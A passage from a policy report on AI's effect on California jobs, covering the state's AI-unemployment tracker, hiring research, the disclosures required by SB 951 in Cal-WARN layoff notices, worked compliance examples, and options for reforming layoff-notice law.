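Initial claims also do not measure how long people stay out of work. The tracker counts one initial claim whether someone takes five weeks or five months to find a job. Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment nationwide has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster.

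Claims data can also overstate AI's role because the tracker includes every claim from a high-exposure job, whatever the cause. A developer whose start-up ran out of money counts the same as one whose employer replaced the team with software. No existing dataset can show whether AI caused a particular job loss, according to the California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026).

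The lab calls the tracker an early warning system. It is quicker than most labor statistics, but it shows job losses only after they happen, so it can't help the state reach workers before a layoff. A Cal-WARN notice, by contrast, is due 60 days before a layoff. The tracker's three-month average adds a further delay. If monthly claims rose by 9,000 and stayed at the new level, the average would rise by only 3,000 in the first month and take three months to show the whole increase.

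### Research on hiring

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million U.S. workers a month, through June 2026. Like Hyman and colleagues, they found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

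Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

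Employers widened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The drop can be consistent with the rise in claims among California graduates because departures in payroll data include people who quit. If fewer people quit in a weak job market, total departures can fall while layoffs rise. The California increase was also concentrated in particular places and industries, so a national average could hide it.

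The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, which is some evidence that AI caused them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work. The gap also persisted when the researchers excluded technology companies and computer occupations.

Education is the biggest complication. Without any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to about 9 points. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than AI could be hurting graduate jobs, or AI could be hurting them because it is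 good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The researchers present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

Other studies have found less evidence of job losses. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the federal government's monthly household survey to look for a jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

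This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a hotel is counted as employed, so the switch doesn't raise the unemployment rate. But the finding does suggest that, so far, young people shut out of exposed occupations have mostly found something else to do. That may still be a serious loss if the new job pays less or offers no chance to advance.

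Job advertisements give another reason for caution. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Iscenko and Millet found openings for junior and senior staff in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. That decline began months before ChatGPT's release, and a technology that mainly replaced beginners should have reduced junior openings more.

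### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that U.S. employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January through November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Newsweek). Total announced cuts for those months fell 41 percent from 2025, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share therefore rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, partly because cuts in other areas, above all government, fell steeply.

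The monthly count is erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times the October figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the report by the Chinese financial site 中财网. A few large companies can cause a jump like that, and the jobs may not disappear for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

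Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. A company with weak sales, or one that hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI. Those cuts are connected to AI, but they don't mean that software now does the work. It is useful to check whether the employer can name the work that AI has changed. Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast both recommend that plans name this work, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

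Employers that fear criticism from staff, customers or legislators can also play down AI's role by describing the same cuts as restructuring. New York asks companies about AI when they file layoff notices, and Giella found that no employer had cited AI in about a year. Challenger's count also can't include companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

Challenger's figures and the tracker's measure very different things. Challenger reports about 13,000 AI-attributed job cuts a month nationwide, while the tracker shows about 50,000 high-exposure claims a month in California alone. Most of those claims would presumably have happened without AI.

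A rough calculation suggests that AI layoffs could be too few to stand out in the statewide claims figures, even if every employer that attributed cuts to AI was telling the truth. California accounts for about 20 percent of all job cuts announced this year. If it has the same share of the cuts attributed to AI, that is about 2,600 a month. If 58 percent of these workers claimed benefits, as in the six layoffs that Hyman and colleagues studied, they would file about 1,500 claims a month, or 3 percent of the high-exposure total. California's share of AI-attributed cuts is probably higher because of its technology companies, but even twice as many claims would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

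### What the evidence can justify

There is a strong case for collecting better data, particularly on hiring. Paragraph 2 of the order called for early warning data from layoff notices, but these notices don't record jobs that companies decide not to fill. The California Employment Development Department plans to combine the state's employment data with measures of AI exposure, including new categories from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. That could reveal headcounts that are falling without layoffs. A count of people still receiving benefits, grouped by AI exposure, would also show whether workers from exposed jobs are taking longer to find new ones.

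The evidence also supports directing help toward Bay Area technology workers, graduates who have lost jobs exposed to AI, and young people trying to enter those occupations. The state can justify this without proving that AI caused the job losses, since a laid-off developer needs a new job either way. But the same program won't suit everyone, because larger unemployment benefits, for example, wouldn't help a graduate who has never qualified for them.

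A benefit reserved for people who lost their jobs to AI would be much harder to defend. Officials would have to establish the cause of each layoff, which they can't do with any dataset, or rely on the employer's explanation. In that case, employers could decide who qualified by how they described a layoff.

Automatic aid that begins when the tracker's figures pass a threshold would also be risky because the figures can change with the seasons. In September, a month the researchers considered normal, the unadjusted average on the observed measure fell 9 percent. A seasonal rise of the same size could trigger unwarranted payments. Legislators would at least need to choose one exposure measure, require seasonal adjustment and set the threshold well above ordinary fluctuations.

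The claims data through October do not support emergency spending on the scale of a recession. Legislators could still prepare for a recession, because AI is improving quickly and layoffs could come later, but they would be acting on a forecast. The data do not justify doing nothing either, because the clearest signs of harm so far are among young people who were never hired and so never filed a claim.

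## What employers must disclose under the law signed in September 2026

SB 951, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, does not change who must give notice under Cal-WARN or when. It requires the notice to include more information if AI or other automation caused the job losses. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom's office said the new worker protections build on the May order, although business groups had objected that the bill would preempt the labor agency's review of Cal-WARN.

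### The added disclosures

The new rules are in section 1401(d) of the Labor Code, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) shows. They apply only when an employer already has to give notice of a mass layoff, closure or relocation, and AI or other automated technology caused it "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The notice must then include:

- the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top;
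- the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, with the occupations and work locations;
- the job functions of those workers that the technology will automate;
- the specific category or type of AI system or other technology.

The employer doesn't have to name the product or its maker, explain why it adopted the technology or offer retraining. Since the law requires a "specific" category, "AI" alone is probably too vague. "A generative AI system that answers customer calls and chats" should be enough.

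The law defines AI as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs." This covers both chatbots and older software that forecasts demand or scores loan applications. The law doesn't define "other automated technology," so the term could also cover self-checkout machines and warehouse robots, and employers gain little by arguing that their software isn't AI.

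The causal test is more likely to cause disputes. The law doesn't define "substantial part." The technology must also replace or automate jobs, so cutting staff only to pay for data centers doesn't meet the test. Oracle laid off 30,000 people in March 2026 to fund AI infrastructure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). If that was the only reason, a similar layoff in California would need an ordinary notice without the AI disclosures.

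### January 2027, not July

SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text has no start date, and according to GovBuddy, most California bills without one take effect on the first day of the following year. Giella gave the date as July 2027. She may have confused SB 951 with SB 947, a law on automated dismissals that Newsom signed the same day and that starts on July 1, 2027. An employer that relied on the later date could send incomplete notices for six months.

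Notice is due 60 days before a layoff, so the law clearly applies only to layoffs on or after March 2, 2027. Notice for a layoff in January or February is due in 2026, under the old rules. The law has no transition rule for an employer that sends its notice early, such as in December for a layoff in April. Including the AI information in that notice would take little effort and avoid a dispute over whether it was required.

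### What EDD must publish and study

EDD must publish a summary of the AI-related notices with its regular Cal-WARN data and post a statewide summary every quarter, though the law sets no date for the first one. These summaries will count only layoffs that are large enough to require a notice and that the employer attributes to technology. A quarter with no entries could mean that AI eliminated few jobs or that employers didn't report its role in layoffs.

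By January 1, 2028, EDD must also report to the Legislature on how AI affects hiring. The report has to include "one or more" of four items:

- recommendations on requiring public notice when an employer permanently stops hiring for an occupation because of AI;
- hiring trends in industries or occupations with different levels of AI exposure;
- a summary of how businesses use AI and how it affects their hiring;
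- a summary of existing research.

EDD could meet the requirement with the research summary alone, but that would add little to the review the labor agency was already due to give Newsom in August. The first item would be the most useful to legislators because it could provide information about hiring, which layoff notices don't cover.

EDD estimated that the April version of the bill would cost it $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year afterward, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026). That version also required EDD to handle notices about hiring freezes, so the final law should cost less. The law came with no appropriation.

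### How the bill changed

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951 on February 2, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). The bill originally proposed a separate statute, the California Worker Technological Displacement Act, with longer notice and more rights than Cal-WARN gives. Workers at companies with 100 or more employees could have bid for other jobs there during the notice period, perhaps avoiding the layoff, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings*. Later amendments removed much of this, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show.

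| | April 2026 | June 22, 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days, as before |
| Trigger | 25 workers or 25 percent of staff, whichever is less | 50 workers in 30 days | Cal-WARN's existing triggers |
| AI's role in the layoff | Whole or primary cause | Whole cause | Whole cause or a substantial part |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
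| State and local government | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Right to bid for other jobs | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | Same | No |
| Notice of AI-related hiring freezes | Yes | Yes | No; EDD studies the idea |
| Name of the AI's developer or seller | Required | Required | Not required |
| Reason for using the AI | Required | Not required | Not required |

The notice period was shortened first, on May 14, when the Senate Appropriations Committee adopted amendments that cut it from 90 days to 60 and removed the 25 percent trigger. Under that trigger, which was in the April text, a company with 80 workers would have had to give notice before replacing 20 of them. The amendments also narrowed the causal test so that a layoff counted only if AI was its whole cause. The texts contain no reason for these changes. Cost probably doesn't explain the shorter period, since EDD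 would process the same notices either way.

The June 22 amendments raised the trigger to 50 workers and replaced the bill's own penalties with Cal-WARN's. They also removed a procedure that would have let anyone report an employer to the Labor Commissioner, using evidence such as public statements or shareholder reports. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, acknowledged that these changes brought it closer to Cal-WARN.

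But the bill still had its own definitions of "employer" and "worker," and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that two overlapping systems would confuse people. It gave the example of a community college district, which would have had to send different notices to contractors and employees and notify different local officials about each. Public employers also objected that the right to bid for jobs would conflict with civil service rules on exams, seniority and rehiring. At the committee's hearing on July 1, Reyes agreed to move the layoff provisions into Cal-WARN itself. As a result, those provisions no longer covered contractors or government bodies, and the bill lost both the right to bid and a ban on dismissing workers without good cause during the notice period.

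Reyes also agreed to widen the causal test to its final wording. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, had complained that it was "nearly impossible to establish" AI as the sole cause of a layoff. It pointed out that New York employers had filed more than 160 layoff notices under that state's AI disclosure rule without attributing any solely to AI. The committee agreed that AI would hardly ever be the only cause of a layoff. Its solution was the wider test, which made the disclosure apply to more layoffs.

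Until the last round of amendments, the bill would have required employers with 75 or more people to tell EDD when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to report. The final amendments replaced this duty with EDD's study, removed the requirement to name the AI's developer or seller, and added the sentence at the top of the notice. CalMatters records the changes in wording but gives no explanation for them. On August 31 the Assembly passed the bill 56 to 15, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 10.

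Employers should check the date of any guide they use. The law firm Ogletree wrote a detailed account of the April version, which included fines and third-party complaints that never became law. GovBuddy has the correct final text, but on October 2 the summary above it still described 90 days' notice and the 25-worker trigger.

### Replacing 60 customer service workers

Suppose a company with 300 people at one California site plans to replace 60 customer service workers with an AI system. Their last day will be September 15, 2027.

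Cal-WARN applies because the site has more than 75 people and the company is laying off more than 50 within 30 days. But only people who have worked there for at least six of the 12 months before the notice deadline count toward the 50. If 11 of the 60 people being laid off joined after mid-January 2027, only 49 count and the company owes no notice under state law. The company would also avoid state notice if it laid off 30 people on September 15 and 30 on October 20. Federal law wouldn't require notice either, because the layoffs affect too small a share of the staff.

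The company should deliver the notice by Friday, July 16, because 60 days before September 15 is Saturday, July 17. The notice goes to the 60 workers and the usual state and local bodies. If the company chooses to arrange job-search help for the workers, it has 30 days from the date of the notice to do so.

**What must it include?** "This notice is for a technology displacement" goes at the top. The AI section could then read:

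> We are laying off 60 customer service representatives at our Fresno office because a generative AI system will take over their work. It will answer billing questions, process refunds and reset passwords by telephone and online chat.

The company must also include everything that Cal-WARN already required.

If a company laid off 60 workers without notice, and each earned $200 a day, five days a week, it would owe about $516,000 in back pay. That is about $8,600 a worker, because 60 calendar days contain about 43 working days. If a court counted every calendar day, the total would be $720,000. The company would also owe lost benefits. Unless it paid the workers within three weeks of ordering the layoff, it could also face a civil penalty of $500 a day for 60 days, up to $30,000.

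It is unclear what a company owes if its notice is on time but omits the AI disclosures. SB 951 created no separate fine, and the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that the bill left Cal-WARN's penalties unchanged. The civil penalty is for failing to give notice "as required by paragraph (2) of subdivision (a)" of section 1401. Subdivision (a) covers the deadline and the recipients, while the AI disclosures are in subdivision (d). The company could argue that it gave the notice required by (a) and owes nothing. The workers could reply that a notice without its required contents does not count as notice, and claim the full back pay.

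The company's argument fits the wording better, but no court can rule on the AI disclosures until they take effect. The Labor Commissioner can enforce all the notice requirements in section 1401 and order temporary relief, which might include a corrected notice. An employer that discovers an omission should correct it quickly. If the company sent a complete notice on August 16 and a court later rejected the first one, the company would be 30 days short of the required notice period instead of 60.

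The company may also need to keep some customer service staff. AB 1609, another law Newsom signed in September, requires businesses to provide a human representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

### When AI is one cause among several

Now suppose the site has 120 customer service workers, who handle 12,000 calls a week, or 100 each. The company loses a large client, and calls fall by a quarter, to 9,000. It then installs an AI system that handles a third of the remaining calls, leaving 6,000 for people to answer. The company now needs only 60 workers, so it lays off the other 60.

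On this account, the lost client and the AI each account for 30 layoffs. But if the company had installed the AI first, the system would have taken 4,000 of the 12,000 calls, and losing the client would have removed another 2,000. AI would then account for 40 of the 60 layoffs, even though the technology and the lost business were the same. Since no individual worker lost a job to only one of the two causes, someone could argue that all 60 layoffs were substantially due to AI.

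AI accounts for at least half the layoffs in each version, so the company probably can't leave it out of the notice. The number to report is less certain. The company could give 30, explain how it reached that figure and add that the other layoffs followed the loss of a client. This would also correct the impression, left by the sentence at the top, that technology caused the whole layoff.

The 50-person threshold applies to the whole layoff, not just to the jobs lost to AI. If AI accounted for 20 of the 60 jobs, the company might still have to disclose them, depending on whether a court considered a third to be a "substantial part." If AI accounted for two or three, the company could easily defend leaving it out. The June version would not have required disclosure in either case, because AI had to be the whole cause of at least 50 layoffs.

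A company that uses AI to run smaller teams is harder to classify. When Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, cut about 40 percent of its staff in February 2026, he said AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" allowed a new way of working. The tools may not do any one person's whole job, but the remaining staff can do more with them. Dorsey also said the business was strong, which makes it difficult to attribute the cuts to another cause. If the company can list tasks that the software will take over from the departing workers, it already has much of the information the notice requires.

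Employers should also compare the notice with what they tell investors. In a Resume.org survey of U.S. hiring managers cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 59 percent admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." A company that credits AI on an earnings call and then omits it from a layoff notice gives its former workers evidence they could use against it. Companies also risk reporting a technology displacement that never happened.

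An employer's best protection is a record made before the layoff. When managers ask for approval to cut jobs, the company can have them list the tasks that will end, the tasks software will take over and any other reasons for the cuts. Whoever drafts the notice can work from that list. Employers should have this process and a revised notice template ready by January 1.

### Using AI to choose whom to lay off

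SB 951 applies when AI takes over the work. An employer that also uses software to decide who loses a job, for example by ranking staff on performance data, needs to consider SB 947. From July 1, 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to decide whether to discipline or fire someone, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person check the decision against other information, such as managers' evaluations and personnel files. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on AI, describe what data about the worker the system used, and name a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which cites CNBC.

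If the company in the example used a scoring tool to pick the 60 workers from the 120, it should assume that the choice counts as a termination decision and have a manager review each name before the notices go out in July. A company that cuts an entire department doesn't have to choose among its workers, so SB 947 is less likely to matter.

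## Choosing further changes to layoff-notice law

The labor agency had not published its recommendations on Cal-WARN by December 6, 2026, so the public does not know which changes it favors. Law firms have made predictions, including Ogletree Deakins, which told clients that the review might lead to lower thresholds for requiring notice or to notices specific to AI. SB 951 introduced a version of the AI notice before the agency's deadline. Any proposal has to settle the same few questions, and some evidence already exists on most of them.

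The order called for a law that responds to industry trends and supplies early warning data. Those goals can conflict. Workers need a notice requirement they can enforce, with penalties and a clear trigger. The state needs complete and honest information, but penalties and publicity give employers reasons to keep layoffs just under the trigger or describe them differently.

### One employer, three ways to cut jobs

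Take a company with 300 people at one California site, including 120 customer service representatives who have all worked there for more than a year. An AI system takes over much of the representatives' work, and the cuts have no other cause. The company could do any of the following:

- lay off 45 representatives on one day;
- lay off 60 over eight months, in monthly rounds of eight and seven;
- lay off nobody, and leave 60 posts empty as people quit or retire over a year.

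| | Cal-WARN, including SB 951 | April bill: 25 workers in 12 months | May bill: 25 workers in 30 days | July draft: report on ending hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 layoffs at once | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the company permanently stops hiring representatives |
| 60 layoffs over eight months | No | Yes | No | Same condition |
| 60 posts lost by attrition | No | Arguable | No | Same condition |

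Current California law doesn't require notice in any of the three cases. The first involves 45 layoffs, below the threshold of 50, the second never reaches 50 in any 30-day period, and the third involves no layoffs. Federal law doesn't require notice in these cases either. In *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, Burns (2026) identified attrition, reduced hiring and gradual restructuring as changes that may not trigger Cal-WARN.

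The two 25-worker versions of SB 951 give different results because they counted job losses over different periods. In April, the bill counted "the elimination of employment positions within any 12-month period," according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement. By late spring, it counted workers displaced within 30 days, according to the successive digests on CalMatters. The shorter period excluded the eight-month layoff even though the threshold stayed at 25.

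Whether the April text of the bill covered attrition is open to argument, because it referred to eliminated positions in one place and to layoffs in another. Employers complained that the bill could apply when a company moved people into new jobs and dismissed no one.

Legislators designed the hiring report, shown in the last column, for hiring freezes, but it could have picked up all three cases, because a company that automates half of a department may well stop recruiting for it. If the company kept hiring even a few representatives, though, it would have had nothing to report.

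### Size thresholds

Lowering the layoff trigger from 50 to 25 would require notice to the 45 people in the first case. It would also cover more employers with little experience of the law. The Senate labor committee's staff thought it made sense to cover employers of every size, since any of them could use AI, but noted that small firms have limited human resources staff and asked whether the bill needed a minimum employer size.

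Under the April bill's 25 percent trigger, a business with eight employees would have had to give 90 days' notice before automating two jobs. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the May amendments dropped the percentage because it applied to small businesses.

Copying New York's rule, often cited as a 25-person trigger, wouldn't require notice for the 45 representatives. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that the 25 full-time employees must also make up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce, unless the layoff reaches 250 employees. Those 45 are 15 percent of a 300-person site. A percentage test favors large sites because the same number of lost jobs is a smaller share of their workforce, even though just as many people need work.

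California's other threshold, 75 people at a facility, matters as much. A company with 70 employees at its only site could replace 60 of them with software and owe no state notice, even if the layoff trigger were lowered. A reasonable compromise would be a trigger of 25 layoffs at sites with 50 or more people, with no percentage test. It would cover the 45 layoffs and the 60 at the smaller company but still exempt the eight-person business.

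### Counting layoffs over a longer period

A longer counting period makes it harder for employers to avoid giving notice by cutting one team at a time. But an employer may not know in January that its layoffs will pass the limit by July, a problem that a lower threshold doesn't create.

Suppose Cal-WARN required notice once layoffs over 12 months reached 50. The company's monthly layoffs, alternating between eight and seven workers, would total 45 after six months and 53 after seven. If notice were due only from the round that reached the threshold, 15 of the 60 workers would receive it. With a threshold of 25, notice would start with the fourth round and 37 workers would receive it, but the other 23 would already have left.

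Legislators could make the duty retroactive, requiring the employer to give back pay to people in the earlier rounds. That would be fair if the company had planned all 60 layoffs from the start, but harsh if it lost a client halfway through. Federal law handles this by counting rounds within 90 days together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. But three of the company's monthly rounds total at most 23 people, so a three-month count with a 25-person trigger would still narrowly miss them.

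Counting layoffs over 12 months and allowing the federal defense for separate causes would work better. An employer that approved a plan to cut 60 jobs would owe notice from the first round, while one that made the same cuts through unrelated decisions would not. Disputes would then be about when managers made the plan, which is easier to establish from emails and budgets than whether AI caused the cuts.

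### Remote workers and contractors

Cal-WARN's definition of a covered facility doesn't mention people who work from home. A company might have 40 people in a Sacramento office and 200 customer service workers at home around the state. If only people in the building count, the company falls below the 75-employee threshold and could lay off all 200 without notice.

New York revised its rules to count remote workers at the site where they are "based," according to Werner and Kriegsfeld. If the home workers were based at the Sacramento office, the count there would be 240. The case for this change is strong because it removes a distinction that has nothing to do with how much warning someone needs. Its main drawback is that a worker in San Diego would appear in a notice sent to officials in Sacramento, about 500 miles away, so the notice should also list the counties where remote workers live.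 The rule would need a default for companies with no office, such as treating all their California staff as one site.

Whether to count contractors is a harder question. Until July, SB 951 counted independent contractors who had worked for the business for at least six of the previous 12 months. A company can end freelance work before it lays off any employees, and contractors don't appear in unemployment claims, so leaving them out hides some of the earliest effects of AI. But the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argued that contingent workers are "categorically different from permanent employees." Local governments worried about owing back pay to the employees of private firms they hire.

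Legislators could require employers to include contractors in the numbers they report without entitling contractors to back pay. This would improve the data and avoid the strongest objection.

It still wouldn't solve the problem of outsourced work. If a bank replaces an outside call center with AI, the call center's owner lays people off because it lost a client. The owner files the notice but may not know why the bank ended the contract. A useful form would include a question about whether a client's automation contributed to the loss of work, with "don't know" as a possible answer.

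### Sixty days or ninety

New York generally requires 90 days' notice. California has considered the same period at least twice: in AB 1356, a 2023 bill that Newsom vetoed, and in the April version of SB 951.

The extra month of notice would give people more time to look for work or start a course while they still had a salary. An employer that has already automated the work could have to pay each worker for about 21 more days. At $200 a day, that is $4,200 each, or $252,000 for 60 people. The cost is lower if the employees still have useful work to do. A company replacing people with software usually spends months buying and testing it, so it can often foresee the layoffs.

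An employer that suddenly loses a client can't give 90 days' notice of layoffs. Cal-WARN has no general exception for sudden business setbacks, so a 90-day rule for every layoff would need one. Limiting the rule to AI layoffs would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because an employer could save a month's wages by attributing the layoffs to another cause.

The April bill was also flawed because it required 90 days' notice but limited back pay to 60 days. An employer that gave 30 days' notice would have owed the same back pay as one that gave none. If the Legislature lengthens the notice period, it needs to raise the back-pay limit as well.

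None of this, including extending the notice period from 60 to 90 days, would help the workers in the three cases above, because their layoffs don't require notice.

### Posts that employers stop filling

Cal-WARN's biggest gap as a source of early warning is its lack of hiring data. The law can require notice of layoffs, but not of a decision to stop hiring. The California Federation of Labor Unions gave the example of Salesforce, which it said had laid off 4,000 support staff and stopped hiring lawyers and software engineers, citing AI.

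The July draft of SB 951 would have required a report when an employer permanently ended hiring for an occupation because of AI, even if everyone already in the job stayed. The employer would have had to tell EDD which jobs it would no longer fill, their locations, the work they involved and the type of technology responsible. It would also have had to report any new positions it created as a result. For example, a company might stop hiring data clerks and start hiring people to check an AI system's work.

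Rural County Representatives of California (RCRC) objected that an employer would have to report even when no one lost a job and the total number of positions stayed the same. EDD would also publish the information. The proposed fine of $500 a day was heavy for failing to report an event that may have no clear date. Managers often delay filling one vacancy, then another, without ever deciding to abolish the occupation.

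The word "permanently" also made the duty easy to avoid. A company could call a freeze temporary and renew it every quarter, or hire one representative a year. The report would have counted only posts occupied at some point in the previous quarter, so if the 60 representatives left evenly over a year, a single report would have covered about 15 of them.

New York's Legislature has chosen an annual report instead. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes a bill, approved by both houses in June, under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report on AI's effect on hiring and business practices. In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). An annual report avoids arguments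 over when a hiring freeze began, but an employer that stopped hiring in January might not report it until the following year.

A simpler design would have larger employers add each worker's occupation to their quarterly filings with EDD, which already collects payroll taxes and keeps employment records. EDD could then see the number of representatives fall from 120 to 60, however the company made the reduction. The figures wouldn't establish the cause, and classifying every job would be a real burden the first time. But no company would have to say whether AI was responsible, and EDD could compare employers that use AI heavily with those that don't. This is the best option for early warning data, and it would catch all three variations, though only after the jobs had started to disappear.

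### New York's layoff question

New York has the longest record of asking employers about AI layoffs. Clark and Foreman reported in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that Hochul announced the idea in January 2025, hoping to collect data on technology's effect on workers. That March, the state's labor department added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to its layoff form. An employer that checks the box must name the technology.

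No company has checked the box. By February 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Accounts from May and July repeat that total, so they may not include newer filings. In December Giella still reported no positive answers but gave no new count. The solid evidence therefore covers about 11 months, most of them in 2025, before AI-attributed job cuts rose sharply nationwide.

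Whether zero out of 160 is surprising depends on how many companies would be expected to say yes. If one in 20 had an AI layoff and reported it, about eight would have said yes, and the chance of getting none would be far below 1 percent. If only one in 100 did, the chance of none would be about 20 percent. Employers nationwide attributed about 5 percent of announced job cuts to AI in 2025, but the share of companies that did so was probably lower, because a few large companies can account for most of those jobs.

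It is therefore still possible that AI rarely causes mass layoffs. All three named companies had discussed adopting AI, but that doesn't show they replaced workers with it. Unions list Amazon among the companies with AI-related cuts, while Amazon said it laid off 16,000 people in January 2026 to make decisions faster. AI can also shrink a workforce by reducing hiring, which layoff forms don't record.

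The form could explain much of the result. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that New York changed the form but not the statute, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but an empty box could mean no, "we don't know" or "we skipped this." The lack of positive answers therefore doesn't show that all 160 companies meant no.

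Employers may also be unsure whether the state wants them to report technology only when it is the sole cause of layoffs or whenever it contributes. This explanation is weaker than the debate over SB 951's causal test suggested. According to National Law Review, New York asks whether technology contributed to the layoffs, and even that loose test produced no disclosures. SB 951's final wording is sensible, but it is unlikely to bring in many more disclosures by itself.

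Many employers most likely treated the box as optional or saw no benefit in checking it, and true AI layoffs were probably also fairly uncommon. Uncertainty about the meaning of AI doesn't adequately explain the lack of reports, because the box covers all automation, including ordinary software and machines, and no filer reported any in almost a year. If employers had been answering carefully, such a broad question should have drawn at least a few unambiguous cases. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

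### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026, requires employers to address in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, Giella reports. It took effect in October, so employers had been filing under it for only about two months by early December. If Connecticut starts to receive positive answers while New York still gets none, doubts about the legal status of New York's form will look like an important reason. The comparison will be imperfect because the states have different industries and Connecticut has fewer layoffs.

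A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the U.S. Department of Labor, which would compile them into a public report. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, said it would provide data on hiring and retraining as well as layoffs.

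A national report would let researchers compare states using the same questions, and someone would notice if a company gave different accounts to different states. But it would still depend on employers to say that AI was the cause. If they won't tell New York, a federal form without better questions or checks could also yield no reports of layoffs caused by AI.

### Testing the explanations

California could find out why employers don't report AI layoffs by varying what it asks them, because each explanation for New York's result predicts a different outcome.

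| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Employers skip the question | More say yes when the form requires yes, no or don't know |
| They don't know what counts | More describe automation when asked who or what will do the work |
| They fear publicity | More say yes when EDD keeps the answer confidential |
| AI reduces hiring, not existing staff | Layoff answers stay at zero, but headcounts fall in exposed occupations |
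| AI causes few mass layoffs | Answers stay near zero in every version, and audits agree |

With 160 filers, EDD could randomly choose 80 to receive a confidential follow-up questionnaire and send the other 80 the same questions, with their answers to be published. If one in ten filers had an AI layoff but would admit it only in private, about eight in the confidential group should report one, and almost none in the public group. If the share were one in 50, the difference would be too small to detect in a single year.

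The questionnaire would have to be separate from the Cal-WARN notice. SB 951 puts the AI disclosures in that notice, which goes to every affected worker, so nothing in it can stay confidential for long.

### Who decides that AI was the cause

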